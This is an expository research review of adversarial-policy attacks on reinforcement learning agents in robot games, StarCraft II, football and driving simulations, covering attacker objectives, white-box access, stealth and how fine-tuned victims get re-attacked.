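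(The reported win rates for Kick and Defend are exactly the same with and without blinding for all five opponents, including the regular goalie. Over 1,000 matches that is very unlikely to happen by chance, so those figures may contain a mistake.)

The gains from curiosity are smaller and less certain. Gong and colleagues ran only 100 matches per evaluation, so a win rate near 75 per cent is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Only the rise from 3 to 27 per cent in Run to Goal is far larger than that margin. They call their method the first to work against ants, but in the same game their regular opponent stops the victim from winning or drawing in 42 per cent of matches, so the new adversary, though much better than the old one, is still worse than an ordinary player.

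Their adversary in You Shall Not Pass also seems to win in a different way from Guo and colleagues'. When Gong and colleagues masked the runner's view of its opponent, the runner's success rate rose from 28 to 99 per cent against Guo and colleagues' adversary, as in earlier masking tests, but only from 18 to 40 per cent against the new one. They present this as resistance to a defence. It also shows that the new adversary cannot be relying only on what the runner observes of it, since it still beats a masked runner 60 per cent of the time. Their pictures show the adversary lying on the ground, so perhaps the runner trips over it.

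An attack that rewards exploration can work without a surrogate of the victim. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* criticises earlier attacks for exploring poorly or for having to train extra models. Its own attack adds a bonus to the adversary's reward, and the paper tests bonuses for state coverage, policy coverage, risk and divergence. In You Shall Not Pass, this attack's win rate was 25 points higher than that of the original method in the same researchers' tests, while Wu and colleagues beat plain PPO by only 10 points. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that poor exploration limits plain PPO in this game more than a lack of information about the victim does.

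### What if the attacker can read the victim's network?

A white-box attacker can see inside the victim's network. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, gave adversaries this access in Google Research Football, a simulated game where each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 victims for 50 million timesteps each, then trained adversaries against them for another 50 million.

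The control adversary observed only the game. A second adversary also received the victim's probabilities for its 19 possible actions and its estimate of how well it was doing. A third received the activations of the victim network's final hidden layer, and a fourth received all of this information. Because the game is close to zero-sum, an adversary that receives the victim's estimate needs to learn much less about which situations favour the adversary.

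All three white-box adversaries outscored the control, and the two with access to the activations did best. After 5 million timesteps they did as well as the control did after 50 million.

This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that their attack gained nothing from the victim's true network. They used the network only to calculate the disturbance term during training, and a learned copy was already good enough for that. The football adversaries instead received the victim's internal state as an input at every step, in training and in play.

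The adversary could in principle work out most of what these inputs contain, because the victim's activations are a function of the game state, which both players observe. White-box access mainly saves the adversary from learning that function by trial and error. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an attacker who knew the victim's percentages from the start would still throw paper, but would not need hundreds of rounds to learn to do so.

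Casper and colleagues argue that this favours defenders, since developers can always inspect their own agent and most attackers cannot. A developer could find a weakness before release with a tenth as much play as an outsider would need.

### Finding the victim's critical moments

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines several of these ideas. The attack trains the same two surrogates as Wu and colleagues and rewards the adversary for changing the victim's action more than the victim's observation. But it gives this reward only in critical states, where a bad action by the victim does the most damage.

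To find these states, the researchers train an auxiliary policy that decides at each step whether to replace the victim's action with a random one. The policy learns to lower the victim's total reward with a limited number of replacements. In You Shall Not Pass, random actions at the chosen moments raised the runner's failure rate from 52 to 79 per cent. The same number of random actions at random moments raised it only to 57 per cent. This is more direct evidence that timing matters than Wu and colleagues' comparison of weights.

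The adversary gains less from this knowledge than the random replacements would suggest. The table shows win rates before and after further training with the critical-state reward:

| Game | Original attack | Guo and colleagues' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 51 → 57% | 74 → 79% | 80 → 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68 → 75% | 80 → 86% | 87 → 91% |
| Sumo Humans | 37 → 43% | 51 → 59% | 60 → 65% |

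The gains are between 4 and 8 points, and some of that could come from longer training. Most of the new attack's lead exists before this stage and comes from reward functions that a language model wrote for each game. An adversary can disturb a victim only through its own posture, which is much weaker than replacing the victim's action.

Access is also a problem, because the search for critical states replaces the victim's actions, which the attacker cannot modify under the paper's threat model. An attacker could run the search on a private copy of the victim, or perhaps on a surrogate if they can only play against the victim, but the paper describes the search with the victim's own policy.

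### What each attack has to know

In all these attacks, the victim is frozen and the attacker can play a very large number of matches against it. The attacks differ in what else the attacker needs and whether it needs this only during training or also in the match itself.

| Attack | Extra access during training | Extra access during the match |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack with plain PPO | None | None |
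| Wu and colleagues | Victim's observations and actions | None |
| Gong and colleagues | Victim's reward | None |
| Bui and colleagues | Victim's observations, actions and reward, and a simulator in which the imitator can play | The imitator's input, in order to predict the next action |
| Casper and colleagues | Victim's action probabilities, value estimate or activations | The same |
| *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* | Victim's observations and actions, and the power to replace its actions | None |

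An attacker can often guess the victim's reward, because the rules of a game usually define who wins. The victim's observations and actions can be harder to get. Wu and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the attacker has them, since both players observe the same environment and an opponent's action shows in its movement. In Pong, anyone can see that a paddle has moved up, but a humanoid's motor commands and the contact forces it senses are not directly visible. An attacker would have to infer them from how the body moves, and Wu and colleagues concede that this would make their attack harder.

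## What should the attacking opponent be trained to maximise?

A model of the victim helps an attacker predict the victim's reactions, but the attacker must still choose what to reward the adversary for. Gleave and colleagues rewarded theirs for winning, which is enough in a zero-sum game. But many games are not zero-sum. Both players may lose points for a draw, and developers often add intermediate rewards, such as points for gathering resources, to help agents learn.

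Suppose an adversary can behave in two ways. The first earns the adversary 5 points and the victim 4. The second earns the adversary 2 points and costs the victim 3. An adversary that maximises its own reward learns the first behaviour, although the victim does well out of it. Guo and colleagues therefore subtract the victim's expected reward from the adversary's:

$$J(\theta) = V^\alpha(s) - V^v(s),$$

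where $\theta$ is the adversary's weights and each $V$ is the discounted reward that a player can expect from state $s$. The first behaviour now scores 5 − 4 = 1 and the second scores 2 − (−3) = 5, so the adversary learns the second. In a true zero-sum game $V^v = -V^\alpha$, so the objective is just twice the adversary's own value and has the same best policy. Guo and colleagues concede that their attack has no advantage there.

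An attacker could also train the adversary only to minimise the victim's reward. If a third behaviour took 4 points from both players, this objective would select it, while the difference between their rewards would give it a score of 0. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls such behaviour self-sabotage. In its example of a cooperative game, one of the adversary's actions reduces the victim's reward by a point whatever the victim does. An adversary that minimises the victim's reward always chooses this action, and the victim learns nothing because no reply would help.

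To fix this, they require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy the victim could have had. That excludes the ruinous action but still allows actions that go badly only because this victim has not learned the right reply. To enforce this, they train the adversary to maximise its own reward alongside a helper agent, and train the helper to steer the adversary towards policies that harm the real victim. In a zero-sum game, the requirement changes nothing, since the strongest attack is already a best response to the victim.

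### What the robot games pay

The points that Guo and colleagues list for the robot games show how much the choice of objective can matter.

| Result for the adversary | Adversary's points | Victim's points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo: win | 1,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sumo: draw | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Sumo: loss | −1,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |
| You Shall Not Pass: stops the runner and stays standing | 1,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 |
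| You Shall Not Pass: stops the runner but falls | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| You Shall Not Pass: runner gets through | −1,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |

In Sumo, only the adversary's points minus the victim's points ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. An adversary trained just to maximise its own points gains nothing by turning a loss into a draw, while one trained just to minimise the victim's points gains nothing by turning a draw into a win.

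In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary can stop the runner while standing or while on the ground. If a loss counts as zero, stopping the runner from the ground is worth half as much as doing so standing when the adversary maximises its own points, and three-quarters as much when it maximises the difference between its points and the runner's. Maximising the difference should therefore help an adversary whose best strategy is to lie down. The win-or-lose reward used in 2019 would value both outcomes equally.

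### The clipped update and its guarantee

The attacker fits two value networks, one for each player's expected reward. Both take only the adversary's observations as input. This works because the victim is frozen, so its expected reward changes only when the adversary's policy does.

For each recorded action, the attacker estimates two advantages: how much better than expected the action turned out for the adversary, $A^\alpha$, and for the victim, $A^v$. With $\rho$ again the action's new probability divided by its old one, and $\bar\rho$ the same ratio limited to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, the action contributes

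$$\min(\rho A^\alpha,\ \bar\rho A^\alpha) - \min(\rho A^v,\ \bar\rho A^v).$$

The first half is the ordinary PPO objective. The second half has the same form with a minus sign, which reverses the effect of the clipping. For example, if an action hurts the victim, with $A^v = -1$, and the new policy makes it 1.5 times as likely, the second half contributes 1.5. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO would cap this contribution at 1.2. Without the cap, the objective keeps rewarding the policy for making the action more likely. Subtracting the larger of the clipped and unclipped products, instead of the smaller, would restore the cap. The published formula may contain a mistake, although the paper's supplement gives the same formula.

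Guo and colleagues also prove a guarantee of monotonic improvement, meaning that no update makes the difference between the two values smaller. The proof has three steps:

1. An earlier result, from the method that preceded PPO, gives a lower bound on the adversary's value after an update.
2. Guo and colleagues derive a matching upper bound on the victim's value.
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower bound on the new difference. If the policy does not change, this bound equals the present difference, so an update that raises the bound cannot reduce the difference.

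Written out, the bound is

$$V^\alpha_{\text{new}} - V^v_{\text{new}} \ \geq\ L^\alpha - L^v - (C_1 + C_2)\, D_{\max}.$$

Each $L$ estimates a player's new value from the states that the old policy visited, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest change in the adversary's action probabilities in any state, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. (The paper subtracts the two constants, but its own inequalities require their sum.)

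The guarantee assumes that the victim stays frozen and that the attacker knows the advantages exactly. It also needs a very heavy penalty on change. The constant for the victim's half is

$$C_2 = \frac{4\gamma \max|A^v|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which for a discount factor of 0.99 is 39,600 times the largest advantage. A policy under that penalty would barely move, so the working algorithm replaces the penalty with clipping and estimates the advantages from samples. The proof therefore covers an idealised version of the attack. Even there, it rules out getting worse but does not promise that the adversary finds the best policy.

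Handling the victim's half of the objective carefully seems to help in practice. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with a plain value estimate, the attack did worse than the original in every game except You Shall Not Pass, and it never won or drew in StarCraft II.

### Results in five games

Guo and colleagues ran both attacks six times in each game. In the robot games, they attacked the released agents that had been most resistant to the original attack. In StarCraft II, they used a small map to save computing time and trained their own victim, which beat the game's built-in bots more than 94 per cent of the time. The win rates below are the highest averages reached during training, so the differences between them do not exactly match the mean gains.

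| Game | Original attack | Value difference | Mean gain over six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 70% | 80% | 8 points |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 73% | 24 points |
| Sumo Humans | 36% | 51% | 15 points |
| StarCraft II | 31% | 98% | 57 points |

In Sumo Ants neither attack won often. The new attack took about 1.4 times as long to run, because it trains an extra network.

The large gap in StarCraft II comes mostly from the reward that Guo and colleagues gave the original attack. Its adversary earned points for killing enemies and for collecting resources, which a player can do without hindering its opponent. When they removed these points and left only 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the original attack also won about 98 per cent of games. An attacker can choose the adversary's reward regardless of the game's official score, and so could have made this change from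 the start. The intermediate rewards did speed up learning, as the value-difference attack levelled off after about 0.8 million steps with them and 1.6 million without.

Guo and colleagues say that the robot games cannot be made zero-sum in this way, because agents need intermediate rewards to learn to stand and run. This is true of the victims, but it is less clear that an adversary that wins while lying on the ground needs such rewards. The adversaries trained by Gleave and colleagues learned from match results alone.

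In a related objection, reproduced in the supplement, a reviewer argues that the original attack was meant to make the victim fail, so the right comparison in StarCraft II is an adversary trained to minimise the victim's reward. Guo and colleagues trained one, and it never won or drew a game. The players start in opposite corners of the map, and the victim has an army by the time an adversary that has built no economy reaches it. In the two Sumo games, the same objective kept the victim from winning about as well as the value difference did, or better, but the adversary won fewer matches, as the scoring would suggest.

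### Does the jumping ant exploit the victim or the rules?

In Sumo Ants, Guo and colleagues' adversary jumps off the arena because the original rules award a draw when a player falls without being touched. It avoided defeat in 88 per cent of matches, on average 37.5 percentage points more than the original attack's adversary, which mostly stood still. The results differ because the original adversary maximises only its own score and so has no reason to seek a draw.

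The evidence that this exploits the rules is strong. Hiding the adversary from the victim made almost no difference. The strategy also works on other opponents. The best of the six adversaries avoided defeat in 89 per cent of matches against its victim and 88 per cent against a regular agent it had never trained against. In You Shall Not Pass, where the adversary depends on the runner's reactions, switching to a regular agent it had never trained against cut this rate from 89 to 60 per cent.

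The draws also don't show that the victim is exploitable. If a draw counts as half a win, the adversary scores between 44 and 50 per cent in two of Guo and colleagues' evaluations, and two equally good wrestlers would each score 50. The victim does badly on the game's own scoring, losing 1,000 points in about 85 per cent of matches, but a better wrestler could avoid that loss only by reaching the adversary before it jumps.

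The rule that Guo and colleagues call unfair is better described as a loophole, since either wrestler could jump. Gleave and colleagues had already closed it. Finding the loophole is still useful to whoever designs the game, but it reveals little about the victim's network.

### When the victim's reward is private

To compute the difference, the attacker must know the victim's reward at every step. Guo and colleagues consider this reasonable, because players can usually see statistics such as the number of enemies killed. If the rewards are hidden, they suggest training the adversary somewhere the rewards are visible and then using it elsewhere. The drop from 89 to 60 per cent in You Shall Not Pass gives some idea of how much this could weaken the attack.

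*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* rejects the assumption that the attacker knows the victim's training reward, because that reward may include terms no outsider would guess, such as a penalty for using too much motor force. The paper's attack uses only whether the victim succeeded.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* moves further from the two-player setting by training bystanders that take no part in the victims' task. These adversaries have no winning score of their own to maximise and cannot see the victims' reward, so the attack rewards them for two visible signs of failure, damage to the victims and delay to their task. A recurrent network estimates this reward when the adversaries see only part of the scene. The attack cut the victims' win rates by 87 to 96 per cent on four StarCraft II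 maps, by 80 per cent in a simulated motorway task and by 40 per cent at a simulated intersection.

### Can the adversary be less conspicuous?

None of these objectives penalises an adversary for looking strange. Casper and colleagues note that attacks on image classifiers are normally expected to be subtle as well as effective, but that researchers have not included subtlety in the definition of an adversarial policy. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, anyone watching could tell that something was wrong with a blocker curled up on the floor.

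Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, give the attacker only partial control of the opponent. At each timestep the opponent follows the adversarial policy $\tilde\pi$ with probability $\epsilon$ and its original policy $\hat\pi$ otherwise:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s) + \epsilon\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s).$$

(This $\epsilon$ is separate from PPO's clipping constant.) The attacker then minimises the victim's expected reward under the mixture. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ gives the ordinary attack. The formula could describe a hijacker who has only intermittent control of a machine, or an attacker who holds back to avoid notice.

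Liu and colleagues prove that a small $\epsilon$ limits both the harm to the victim and the change in how often the game visits each state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the victim's value changes by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the distribution of states shifts by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where the shift is the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Such a sum can never exceed 2. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the bound is 39.6, so it says nothing at all. It starts to bite only when the attacker controls about 1 per cent of timesteps or fewer.

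The case for stealth therefore rests on experiments in RoboSumo, a wrestling game for multi-legged robots. Liu and colleagues found that an adversary with $\epsilon = 0.2$ shifted the victim's observations much less than an unconstrained one with the same win rate. In videos, opponents with a smaller $\epsilon$ also look more like ordinary wrestlers.

Stealth makes attackers less effective, though. Counting a draw as half a win, attackers against an undefended victim scored 0.90 with full control, 0.78 with $\epsilon = 0.7$ and 0.59 with $\epsilon = 0.3$. The last score is close to the 0.5 that two equal wrestlers would each get. The unconstrained adversary in the equal-win-rate comparison was therefore presumably well below full strength.

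Mixing the two policies at every timestep also changes which weaknesses an attacker can find. A humanoid that follows its usual policy 80 per cent of the time probably can't lie down and hold a contorted pose.

### Paying the adversary to explore

An adversary can have the right objective and still never stumble on a winning strategy. The four exploration bonuses in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* encourage different kinds of search:

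- State coverage rewards the current adversary for spreading its matches over many different states.
- Policy coverage does the same but also counts the states that earlier versions of the adversary visited, so the adversary has to keep finding new ones.
- Risk rewards it for keeping the victim near a state chosen by the attacker, by default the victim's starting position.
- Divergence rewards it for acting differently from its own past versions.

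For the coverage bonuses, the attack judges how unfamiliar a state is by its distance from the nearest states on record.

A bonus can also distract the adversary from winning, so the attack multiplies the bonus by a weight $\tau = 1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises whenever the adversary's results get worse. For example, with a step size of 10, if the win rate falls by 5 percentage points, $\lambda$ rises by 0.5 and the weight drops from 1 to 0.67.

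With the policy-coverage bonus and this adjustment, the win rate in Kick and Defend rose to 56.96 per cent, from 47.02 per cent for the original attack. The gain was larger in You Shall Not Pass, where the attack won 83.91 per cent of matches, but it depended on including the victim's states in the bonus. When the bonus covered only the adversary's states, the win rate fell back to about 60 per cent. Driving the victim into unfamiliar situations evidently helps the attack more than having the adversary try new postures.

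The paper excludes Guo and colleagues' attack from the comparison on the ground that it is equivalent to the original attack in zero-sum games. But Guo and colleagues' attack won 73 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass, 24 points more than the original, so it is a more demanding benchmark, even allowing for differences in set-up.

The new blocker also behaves differently. In the paper's pictures, the original adversary collapses and fails to stop the runner, while the new one moves to intercept the runner and makes it fall. The paper calls this a natural blocking skill. If so, lying on the ground was easy for PPO to find but was not the best response to this runner, and a higher win rate does not necessarily mean that the runner is malfunctioning more severely. A masking test on the new blocker would help show how many of its wins come from confusing the runner and how many from ordinary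 blocking.

### Rewards written by a language model

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to design the adversary's reward. The model receives a description of the game and its variables, and writes four candidate reward functions. The attacker briefly trains an adversary on each one and records how the adversary's success rate and the parts of its reward change. The model uses these records to pick the best candidate, which becomes the starting point for the next four. The process settled within four rounds and 32 calls to the model.

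Once the reward is fixed, the attacker trains the adversary in full. The language model plays no part in the critical-state stage that follows.

Besides the three humanoid games, the paper tests the attack in three simulated driving tasks. The table gives attack success rates there.

| Driving task | Original attack | Guo and colleagues' attack | Language-model reward | With critical states added |
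|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging from a slip road | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Leaving the motorway | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Cut-in from a slip road | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

The written reward beats both older objectives by at least 10 points in every driving task. In the humanoid games, it beats Guo and colleagues' attack by 6 to 9 points. Part of its advantage may come from extra search, because the attacker trains up to 16 trial adversaries before the main run.

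The paper describes the rewards as tailored to each victim's weaknesses, but the one for Sumo Humans seems to encourage good wrestling in general. It rewards the adversary for keeping its torso high, upright and steady, for controlling the ring and for unbalancing its opponent, and it puts more weight on aggression as the win rate rises. An adversary trained this way should beat many wrestlers, not only the victim. Researchers could test how much of its success is specific to this victim by playing it against agents it has not trained against, as Guo and colleagues did with their adversary.

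## How soon is a fine-tuned victim beaten again?

All the attacks described so far rely on a frozen victim. A developer can respond by fine-tuning the victim, which means training it further against the opponent that beat it. Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned the runner in You Shall Not Pass, and it learned to get past its adversary. They then ran the same method once more to train a new adversary, which beat the improved runner.

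### Fine-tuning the runner

Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the runner, one against only the adversary and the other against either the adversary or the regular blocker, chosen at random for each match. They froze the blockers and trained the runner with the same algorithm and win-or-lose reward they had used for the adversary. They also searched for better fine-tuning settings, but found little difference and kept the old ones.

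The adversary's win rate fell from 87 per cent to around 10 against both copies of the runner. The copy trained only against the adversary got worse at playing the regular blocker because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one because both depend on the same weights. The copy trained against the mix kept more of its old skill, and its losses to the regular blocker rose only from 48 to 57 per cent.

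### The new adversary

New adversaries trained against the two fine-tuned runners won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original runner. The talk slides of Gleave and colleagues give exact rates for one fine-tuned runner but label it only "hardened", so it could be either of the two.

| Blocker | Wins against original runner | Wins against hardened runner |
|---|---|---|
| First adversary | 86% | 11% |
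| New adversary | 76% | 88% |

The original runner gets through 14 per cent of the time against whichever of these two blockers is harder for it, and the hardened runner gets through 12 per cent of the time against its harder blocker. By this measure, fine-tuning gained nothing. Keeping both runners and choosing between them at random before each match would not help much, because the new adversary beats both. The best mix uses the hardened runner in about one match in nine and guarantees a success rate of only 23 per cent.

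The new adversaries also win differently. The first one made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones lie on the ground and trip it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning protects against attacks that work by confusing the victim. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* also presents the adversaries' having to use more familiar tricks as good news.

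The new adversary stops the original runner 76 per cent of the time, compared with 47 or 48 per cent for the regular blocker. It never trained against that runner, so it may have learned a fairly general way of blocking. But the original and fine-tuned runners share most of their training, so beating both is only weak evidence that the method is general.

The hardened runner still has a fault that a competent player would not. A limp body on the ground almost never stopped the original runner, so an obstacle alone is not enough to explain the falls. The new adversary must either place itself where the runner is about to step or induce the runner to step badly. Hiding the new adversary from the hardened runner, as in the earlier masking test, would help separate these explanations. Until that is done, I consider the change from confusion to tripping modest progress in one game.

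### How much time the attacker needs

Each new adversary was trained for 20 million timesteps, the same as the first. That takes about eight hours and equals 1.5 to 2.9 per cent of a victim's original training. If Gleave and colleagues again trained five adversaries and kept the best, the total was about 40 hours.

These figures are upper limits on how long the attack takes to work. The paper plots win rates during the first attack but not the second, so it does not report when the second attack first succeeds. The new adversary could have overtaken the fine-tuned runner after 5 million timesteps or only near the end of training. Czempin and Gleave later used this time, measured as the number of timesteps before an adversary first outperforms its victim, to judge how well a defence works.

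The developer doesn't clearly need less training than the attacker. If fine-tuning also took 20 million timesteps, as the shared procedure implies, both sides train for the same number of timesteps per round, and the attacker trains last. Wu and colleagues add that a game company cannot retrain its agent after every match. It has to collect many matches first, and then make sure that the retrained agent still plays well against everyone else.

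### Why beating the old adversary proves little

Let $u(x, y)$ again be the probability that runner $x$ gets past blocker $y$, with $a$ for the first adversary and $o$ for the regular blocker. Fine-tuning against the adversary alone looks for a runner that makes $u(x, a)$ large. Fine-tuning against an even mix looks for one that makes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(x, a) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(x, o)$$

large. A robust runner needs a high success rate against its worst opponent, and for any runner

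$$\min_y u(x, y) \ \leq\ u(x, a).$$

The hardened runner's 89 per cent success rate against the old adversary is only an upper limit on its worst-case success rate. It succeeded in just 12 per cent of games against the new adversary, so its worst-case rate can be no higher than that.

Fine-tuning can make a victim easier to beat, as in rock-paper-scissors. The earlier victim slightly favoured rock, so an attacker who always threw paper gained 0.1 per round. If the victim trains against that attacker, it learns to throw scissors every time and wins every round. A new attacker can then win every round by always throwing rock, so the victim's shortfall rises from 0.1 to 1.

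Mixing in a regular opponent does not prevent this. Suppose half the training matches are against a player who throws each shape a third of the time. Overall, the victim then faces paper two-thirds of the time and the other shapes a sixth each. Always throwing scissors earns 0.5 per round, more than any alternative, so the victim learns the same exploitable habit. A neural network trained for a limited time may not learn to throw scissors every time, but nothing in the objective rules that out.

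According to MIT Technology Review, researchers usually test an image classifier on pictures it has not trained on, but they often train and test a reinforcement learning agent in the same environment. A fine-tuned victim has already trained against the old adversary. A high win rate against that adversary shows that the training worked, but is weak evidence of how the victim will do against opponents it has not met. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the victim may move to a new local equilibrium, where the old adversary fails and an unseen one succeeds.

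An agent that hasn't been fine-tuned can also do well against one adversary but poorly against others. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), an expert controller for a simulated wind farm performed well against the first adversary, which tampered with its sensor readings. Against four others, the farm's power output fell almost to that of a farm with no such control.

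### Forgetting how to play regular opponents

Wu and colleagues used the same algorithm to retrain their victims against the adversaries from their own surrogate-based attack. The retrained victims won more than 95 per cent of games against those adversaries in both You Shall Not Pass and Pong.

They then played 100 games against a regular agent. The retrained runner won between 6 and 25 per cent of the games, with a mean of 16.3. Even the masked runner in Gleave and colleagues' experiments won 22 per cent.

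The retrained runner and the masked runner both almost always beat the adversary and usually lose to a regular blocker, which may not be a coincidence. The adversary's posture makes a runner move badly, and the easiest way to resist that may be to stop reacting to opponents. A runner that trains only against this adversary gets no reward for keeping its useful reactions. If this conjecture is right, masking the retrained runner should hardly change how it plays, and that would be easy to check.

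In Pong, the retrained victim won 40 to 44 per cent of games against a regular agent, with a mean of 41.4 per cent. Two equally good players would each win at most half their games, so this result is much milder than the one in You Shall Not Pass.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the victims forgot because they were retrained only against the adversary, and proposed adding matches against a regular agent. A result from Gleave and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned a runner against a mix of adversarial and regular opponents, and its win rate against the regular blocker fell by only 9 percentage points.

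Forgetting may get worse when a developer has to fine-tune the victim repeatedly. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) reports that repeated fine-tuning made a goalkeeper agent worse in situations it had handled earlier. The paper suggests two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting and a gradual loss of the network's ability to learn. No attacker was involved, so the problem comes from the fine-tuning.

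### Retraining on mixed matches

Guo and colleagues retrained victims on matches that were half against a regular agent and half against their own adversary. The table shows the percentage of matches that the victim won or drew before and after retraining.

| Game | Against the adversary | Against a regular agent |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 26 → 68 | 14 → 15 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 30 → 93 | 60 → 59 |
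| Sumo Humans | 63 → 90 | 87 → 92 |
| Sumo Ants | 97 → 98 | 55 → 59 |
| StarCraft II | 2 → 89 | 47 → 87 |

None of the victims became noticeably worse against the regular agent, whereas Gleave and colleagues measured a 9-point loss. But Guo and colleagues played only 100 matches, so a rate near 60 per cent is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The kicker already lost most of its matches against the regular goalie, so it had little skill to forget.

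The large improvement in StarCraft II is unrelated to resisting an adversary. Perhaps the victim had not finished learning the game, or it learned to beat this particular regular agent. Testing the victim against several unfamiliar regular agents would help distinguish these explanations.

Guo and colleagues also varied the share of matches against the adversary from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. A larger share generally made the victim more robust to that adversary and worse against the regular agent. In You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, a share of 10 per cent already helped. No single share was best for every game. In Sumo Ants the share made almost no difference, which is expected because the adversary there jumps off the arena to force a draw.

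### Does it matter which adversary the victim trains against?

A victim that has learned to beat one adversary may still lose to another. To test this, Guo and colleagues took victims retrained against either their own adversary or the original attack's, and matched each victim with the adversary it hadn't been retrained against. Guo and colleagues' attack is the stronger one in most of these games. The table again gives the percentage of matches that the victim won or drew.

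| Game | Retrained on the stronger adversary, plays the weaker | Retrained on the weaker adversary, plays the stronger | Not retrained, plays the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 66 | 35 | 26 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 94 | 86 | 30 |
| Sumo Humans | 82 | 71 | 63 |
| Sumo Ants | 91 | 91 | 97 |
| StarCraft II | 99 | 4 | 2 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that developers should retrain against the strongest adversary available, because a victim retrained this way should also beat weaker ones. The clearest case is StarCraft II, where retraining against the weaker adversary was almost useless against the stronger one, while retraining against the stronger adversary protected the victim in 99 per cent of games against the weaker one.

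Strength alone does not explain the table, however, because retraining seems to protect a victim against adversaries that resemble the one it has met. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner retrained against the weaker adversary resisted the stronger one in 86 per cent of matches, nearly as often as the runner retrained against the stronger one (93 per cent). A likely reason, based on Guo and colleagues' analysis of the victims' activations, is that both attacks seem to exploit similar weaknesses in the three humanoid games. In StarCraft II, by contrast, they put the victim's network into very different states.

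*Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to move robustly, describes a similar problem. If the attacker stops improving during training, the robot overfits to a weak adversary. The paper therefore trains the attacker on the difference between the attacker's expected reward and the robot's, much as Guo and colleagues do.

The StarCraft II result also shows that a test against the old adversary can mislead. After retraining against the weaker adversary, the victim avoided defeat in 87 per cent of games against that adversary, so a developer could reasonably have concluded that the weakness was fixed. But another existing adversary, which had never trained against this version of the victim, still beat it in 96 per cent of games.

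Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against their retrained victims, and the defence failed. The other two early studies of retraining, by Wu and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, did not include this test, as Czempin and Gleave point out about the latter. The high scores in those two studies therefore show resistance to known adversaries, but not how soon a new one would succeed.

### Later re-attacks

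*SUB-PLAY* (2024) tested repeated retraining in a simulated game where a team of predators chases prey. The predators are the victims, and the attacker controls the prey but can observe only part of the scene. The attack was still effective after five rounds of retraining. The paper suggests that retraining does not necessarily bring the victims closer to an equilibrium, so they may keep the same weakness or develop a different one.

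The attack was also quick. With one of the two learning algorithms tested, the victims trained for an average of 32 hours and the adversaries for 46 minutes. Across both algorithms, the attack took 2.39 per cent of the victims' training time, which is within the range for the robot games.

*SUB-PLAY* also tested changing the victims while they were in use. Continual fine-tuning helped only a little, probably because each new policy stayed close to the last. Switching among several policies hardly weakened the attack if the attacker could train against all of them, but did weaken it if the attacker had access to only a third of them. Similarly, in Kick and Defend, Guo and colleagues' adversary still won about 80 per cent of matches against a victim that chose at random between two policies before each match.

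In 2025, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested retraining as a defence against its bystander adversaries in small StarCraft II battles. Simple retraining raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0 to 80 per cent, but cut their win rate without an attack from 95 to 35 per cent. Wu and colleagues observed the same forgetting.

The researchers then tried the training method from *PATROL*, which aims for an equilibrium, on a different map. Victims trained this way won 82 per cent of games under attack. After the researchers changed the number of adversaries and retrained them, the victims won 38 per cent. Victims without the defence had won 4 per cent under the original attack, so some protection may have survived. But because the number of adversaries changed, this was more than a simple re-attack, and the 38 and 4 per cent figures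 are not strictly comparable.

In 2026, Ding trained new PPO opponents against frozen agents in the fighting game Street Fighter. The opponents won more than 90 per cent of games against those trained with ordinary PPO. These agents had not been fine-tuned against an earlier adversary, so this was a first attack rather than a repeat attack.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) repeats the contest between attack and defence over eight generations, but uses programs written by coding agents instead of trained opponents. In one task, a simulated car had to drive 60 metres along an empty road while programs attacked its software. The car reached the goal in 18 of 40 trials. New attacks defeated earlier defences, and later countermeasures partly reversed the losses. Each coding session lasted at most 40 minutes, so such an attacker may need much less time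 than one that trains a neural network, although the task is too different for a direct comparison.

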